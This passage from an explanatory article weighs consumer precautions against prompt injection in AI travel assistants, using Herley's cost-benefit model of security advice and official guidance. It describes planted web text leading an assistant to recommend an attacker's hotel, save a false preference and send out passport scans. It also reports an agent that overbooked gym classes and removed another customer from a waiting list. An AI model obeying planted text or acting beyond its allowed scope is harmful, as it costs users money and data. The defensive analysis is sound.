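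| Enter the card by hand | Paying | A reservation that takes no payment at first; a bad hotel he chooses himself | 3 minutes; the assistant can't complete a paid booking alone | Delete the stored card beforehand |
| Look through the memory afterwards | Influencing later trips | A false preference that sounds plausible | 2 minutes | Do it at all, once the trip is booked |

All eight precautions would take him 28 minutes, but some make others unnecessary. He has no new notes to review if the research chat can't save memories, and no approval prompt to read if he makes the booking himself. He could do the research in a new chat, logged out and with the mailbox disconnected, then compare two hotels and pay by hand. That takes 22 minutes, but the assistant no longer does the booking for him.

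These precautions stop the passport theft and the unwanted booking even if the model fully follows the planted text. But the user still sees the false recommendation and may book the attacker's hotel himself. Of the precautions he chose, only comparing the two hotels protects him from that.

A separate email address is a compromise between connecting the whole mailbox and disconnecting it. Benjamin Bechtloff, an AI agent researcher at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and the guest on the BSI podcast, used a throwaway address and phone number when he had an agent look for a removal company. The man could forward only the flight confirmation to such an address and connect that mailbox instead. The assistant could still follow changes to the booking but would have no access to the passports. He would have one more account to look after, and one of the podcast's hosts remarked that people never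 throw these addresses away.

### Why the protections can't be multiplied

How much protection several precautions give together depends on whether they fail against the same attacks. Suppose three precautions fail against 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks. Multiplying these rates gives the share of attacks that get past all three, 0.6%, only if the failures are independent. If the attacks that get past the best precaution also get past the other two, that share is 10%, and the weaker two add no protection.

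The man's own checks depend on each other in this way. Let B be the event that he believes the false recommendation, and A the event that he approves the booking. The chance that the attacker gets the booking is

P(B and A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

Suppose he believes the recommendation half the time, and would approve a bad booking half the time if the prompt were the first he had heard of the hotel. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that he believes the recommendation and approves the booking. But by the time he sees the prompt, he has already read that this hotel is the best choice, and the name and price match what he read. If he therefore approves it 80% of the time, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

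There seems to be no published experiment that tests the same people on both summaries and approval prompts. When researchers tested the two separately, participants missed most attacks. Missing an attack in the summary plausibly makes users more likely to approve it, because attackers aim, as Arntz describes it, to turn a fraudulent request into the assistant's own recommendation.

Precautions that rely on the model tend to fail together. A narrow request, a typed warning and a second assistant all help only if a model resists the planted text, so a single text can defeat all three. The same text can make the assistant praise the hotel, leave out its cancellation terms and save a note that the man prefers that chain.

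Precautions that rely on the man's attention have a different weakness, which is that they can all fail together. If he finishes the planning late at night, he may skip the comparison, the prompt and the memory review.

Some failures make other precautions worthless. Cormac Herley notes in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that a strong password brings no benefit on a computer with a keylogger, a program that records everything the user types. Similarly, reading every approval prompt carefully doesn't protect the passports if the assistant can send them out in a web request that triggers no prompt.

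Combining precautions that fail for different reasons is therefore better than adding more of the same kind. Disconnecting the mailbox works even if the model fails to resist an injection or the man is tired when the prompt appears. Willison (2025) argues that a security fix, applied correctly, should work every time. Disconnecting the mailbox meets that standard for the passports if he remembers to do it and hasn't left copies elsewhere, but no precaution in the table meets it for the recommendation.

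### The case for asking users to be careful

OpenAI presents user caution as one layer of protection alongside model training, monitoring and restrictions on what its tools can do. It also argues that users should make informed decisions about risk. When someone connects an app, ChatGPT shows what data the app may access and what could go wrong. OpenAI compares prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, a threat that everyone had to learn about.

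The best argument for this position is that only the user knows some of the relevant facts. The maker can't tell whether the man needs his mailbox for this trip, or whether he would accept a non-refundable room. An automatic check can compare a booking with his request, but not with a condition he never mentioned.

The weakness of these precautions is that many require continuous attention. OpenAI compares watching an agent on a banking site to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. A person who must watch the agent throughout a task saves little effort by delegating it. The company that makes the assistant also chooses its default settings, and it benefits when people connect more accounts.

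### When ignoring advice is rational

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. Let C be the yearly cost of following a piece of advice, Δp the amount by which it lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H the harm to each victim. The advice is worth following only if

C < Δp × H

Most advice, he thought, meets only the much weaker standard of reducing the risk at all. Its writers ignore the value of users' time and describe the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens.

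His main example was advice to check web addresses for signs of *phishing*, in which criminals use fake messages and sites to steal logins. He estimated that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year and assumed that each victim spent 10 hours sorting it out, so the average user lost 0.0037 × 600 = 2.22 minutes a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as it would save even if it prevented every attack. He put US phishing losses at only $60 million a year, about 33 cents for each adult online, and banks usually covered them.

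The same calculation gives very different results for different AI assistant precautions. In the next table, a victim loses 10 hours, valued at $30 an hour, plus $5,000 in the last column. All the times and losses are illustrative.

| Habit | Time per year | Cut in yearly risk needed to justify it | Cut needed if the victim also loses $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting access once a year | 10 minutes | 1.7 percentage points | 0.1 points |
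| Ten checks before large payments | 60 minutes | 10 points | 0.6 points |
| Checking summaries for three minutes a day | 1,095 minutes | Impossible: costs more than a certain attack | 10.3 points |

Checking everything daily doesn't seem worth the time for most people, but spending a few minutes in the settings could easily be. The hotel comparison is also worthwhile. It costs $5 of the man's time, so for a $1,500 booking it pays for itself if it removes a 1 in 300 chance of losing the whole amount.

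Nobody has published the share of users whom prompt injection harms each year, which is the most important number. Herley faced the same problem with passwords and said that advisers who lack a victimisation rate fall back on the worst case. Risk also varies widely between people, which his averages don't show. A financial controller who receives false invoices faces a much higher risk than someone who asks an assistant for recipes, and Herley recommended aiming advice at the people most at risk.

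His model is also weaker for harms other than lost time or money, such as a leaked medical letter, which has no obvious value of H. The risk may also rise if everyone follows the model, since attackers have more reason to target assistants whose users never check anything.

Herley wanted security advisers to drop outdated instructions and rank the rest by importance. At the time, the US government's list for home users had 51 tips, each with at least a page of explanation. He ends his paper by noting that he isn't telling people to ignore security advice.

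### Putting the defence in the tools

Apollo Raines, who develops an AI code review service, puts most of the responsibility on the makers of AI assistants. Raines told Arntz in October 2026 that people have learned to distrust email but not their assistants, so the defence has to be built into the tools, and partly into the model itself. Raines wants every vendor to strip hidden text before the model reads it, though each new way of encoding text creates another vulnerability. Raines also considers human approval of payments necessary. OpenAI likewise wants a person to confirm purchases, so their disagreement is about how much to ask of users.

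The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. In its December 2025 post for security professionals, David C therefore asks designers to limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds, relying mainly on safeguards that don't use a language model. He also recommends logging failed actions, because attackers usually need several tries. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be unsuitable for the system.

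The post recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the assistant planning the trip would lose access to the mailbox and the booking account as soon as it read a stranger's review, since a reviewer has no right to use either. The man would still have to step in to book, but he wouldn't have to remember to disconnect anything. Most of the access limits in the table fail when the user forgets to do that.

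This seems the strongest position in the dispute, because it gives the work to makers, who can do it once for everybody. Herley's estimate also supports it. He valued one minute a day from 180 million American adults at $15.9 billion a year, using twice the US minimum wage, so a maker can spend a great deal on a better default before it costs more than the advice it replaces. However, the rule does nothing about the false recommendation, and someone still has to decide whether to believe it.

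### Official advice to ordinary people

In August 2026 the Centre urged organisations to limit agents' access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Under the guidance, organisations should not rely on prompting alone, the news site DIGIT reports. The guidance also calls for a human to be accountable for the decision to use an agent, for its access and for the consequences. A company can give these duties to trained staff, but at home the same person chooses the agent, sets its permissions and suffers the loss.

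Some agencies do address the public directly. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published advice for individuals and families, among others, after an agent, with no attacker involved, booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. ASD (2026) tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve their actions. By that standard, the man could have an assistant research hotels but should not give it access to a mailbox full of passport scans.

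The gym case is also a reason to limit an agent's access. The limits protect people from the agent's own mistakes as well as from planted text, so the same ten minutes in the settings prevents more harm.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for everyday users* lists prompt injection among five main risks and notes that it matters most when an assistant is connected to files or tools. Its practical steps include using placeholders for names and changing the default passwords on smart toys, but not limiting which accounts an assistant can reach. Get Safe Online's *Using AI safely and responsibly*, a leaflet for the British public, warns against acting too readily on AI buying recommendations but doesn't mention that someone may have planted them.

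| Advice | What it mainly asks of users | Mentions prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| ASD, August 2026 | Low-risk tasks only, no broad access, approve actions | No, though ASD's guidance on adopting agents does |
| BSI podcast | Share only necessary data and permissions; take the last step yourself | Yes |
| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Don't paste in anything you wouldn't post publicly; check before acting | Yes |
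| Get Safe Online | Keep sensitive details out; check other sources | No |

ASD and BSI come closest to meeting Herley's request for priorities, because they put limited access and human control of important actions ahead of general vigilance. Some experts go further and don't use the products for anything sensitive. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), would love an agent's help but doesn't trust any commercial one with his email or bank details. He thinks the companies rushed these agents to market without enough security.

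### Who pays for a bad booking

Herley's argument relied partly on banks refunding their customers. US rules limited a customer's liability for many unauthorised transfers to $50 if they reported the loss within two days of discovering it, even if they had been careless. A payment may not count as unauthorised, however, if the customer gave the card to an agent that was then fooled, or if the customer clicked "Allow".

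Bechtloff thinks people who let their own agent use their credit card online are responsible for what it does. He isn't a lawyer, and the podcast host had asked about a holiday the user didn't like, not about an attack. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. That guidance covers a hotel's booking agent but not the man's personal assistant.

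If users bear these losses themselves, H in Herley's formula is larger than it was for phishing, and more precautions are worth the effort. The makers then also have less financial reason to prevent the losses, although they are the ones who can change the product.
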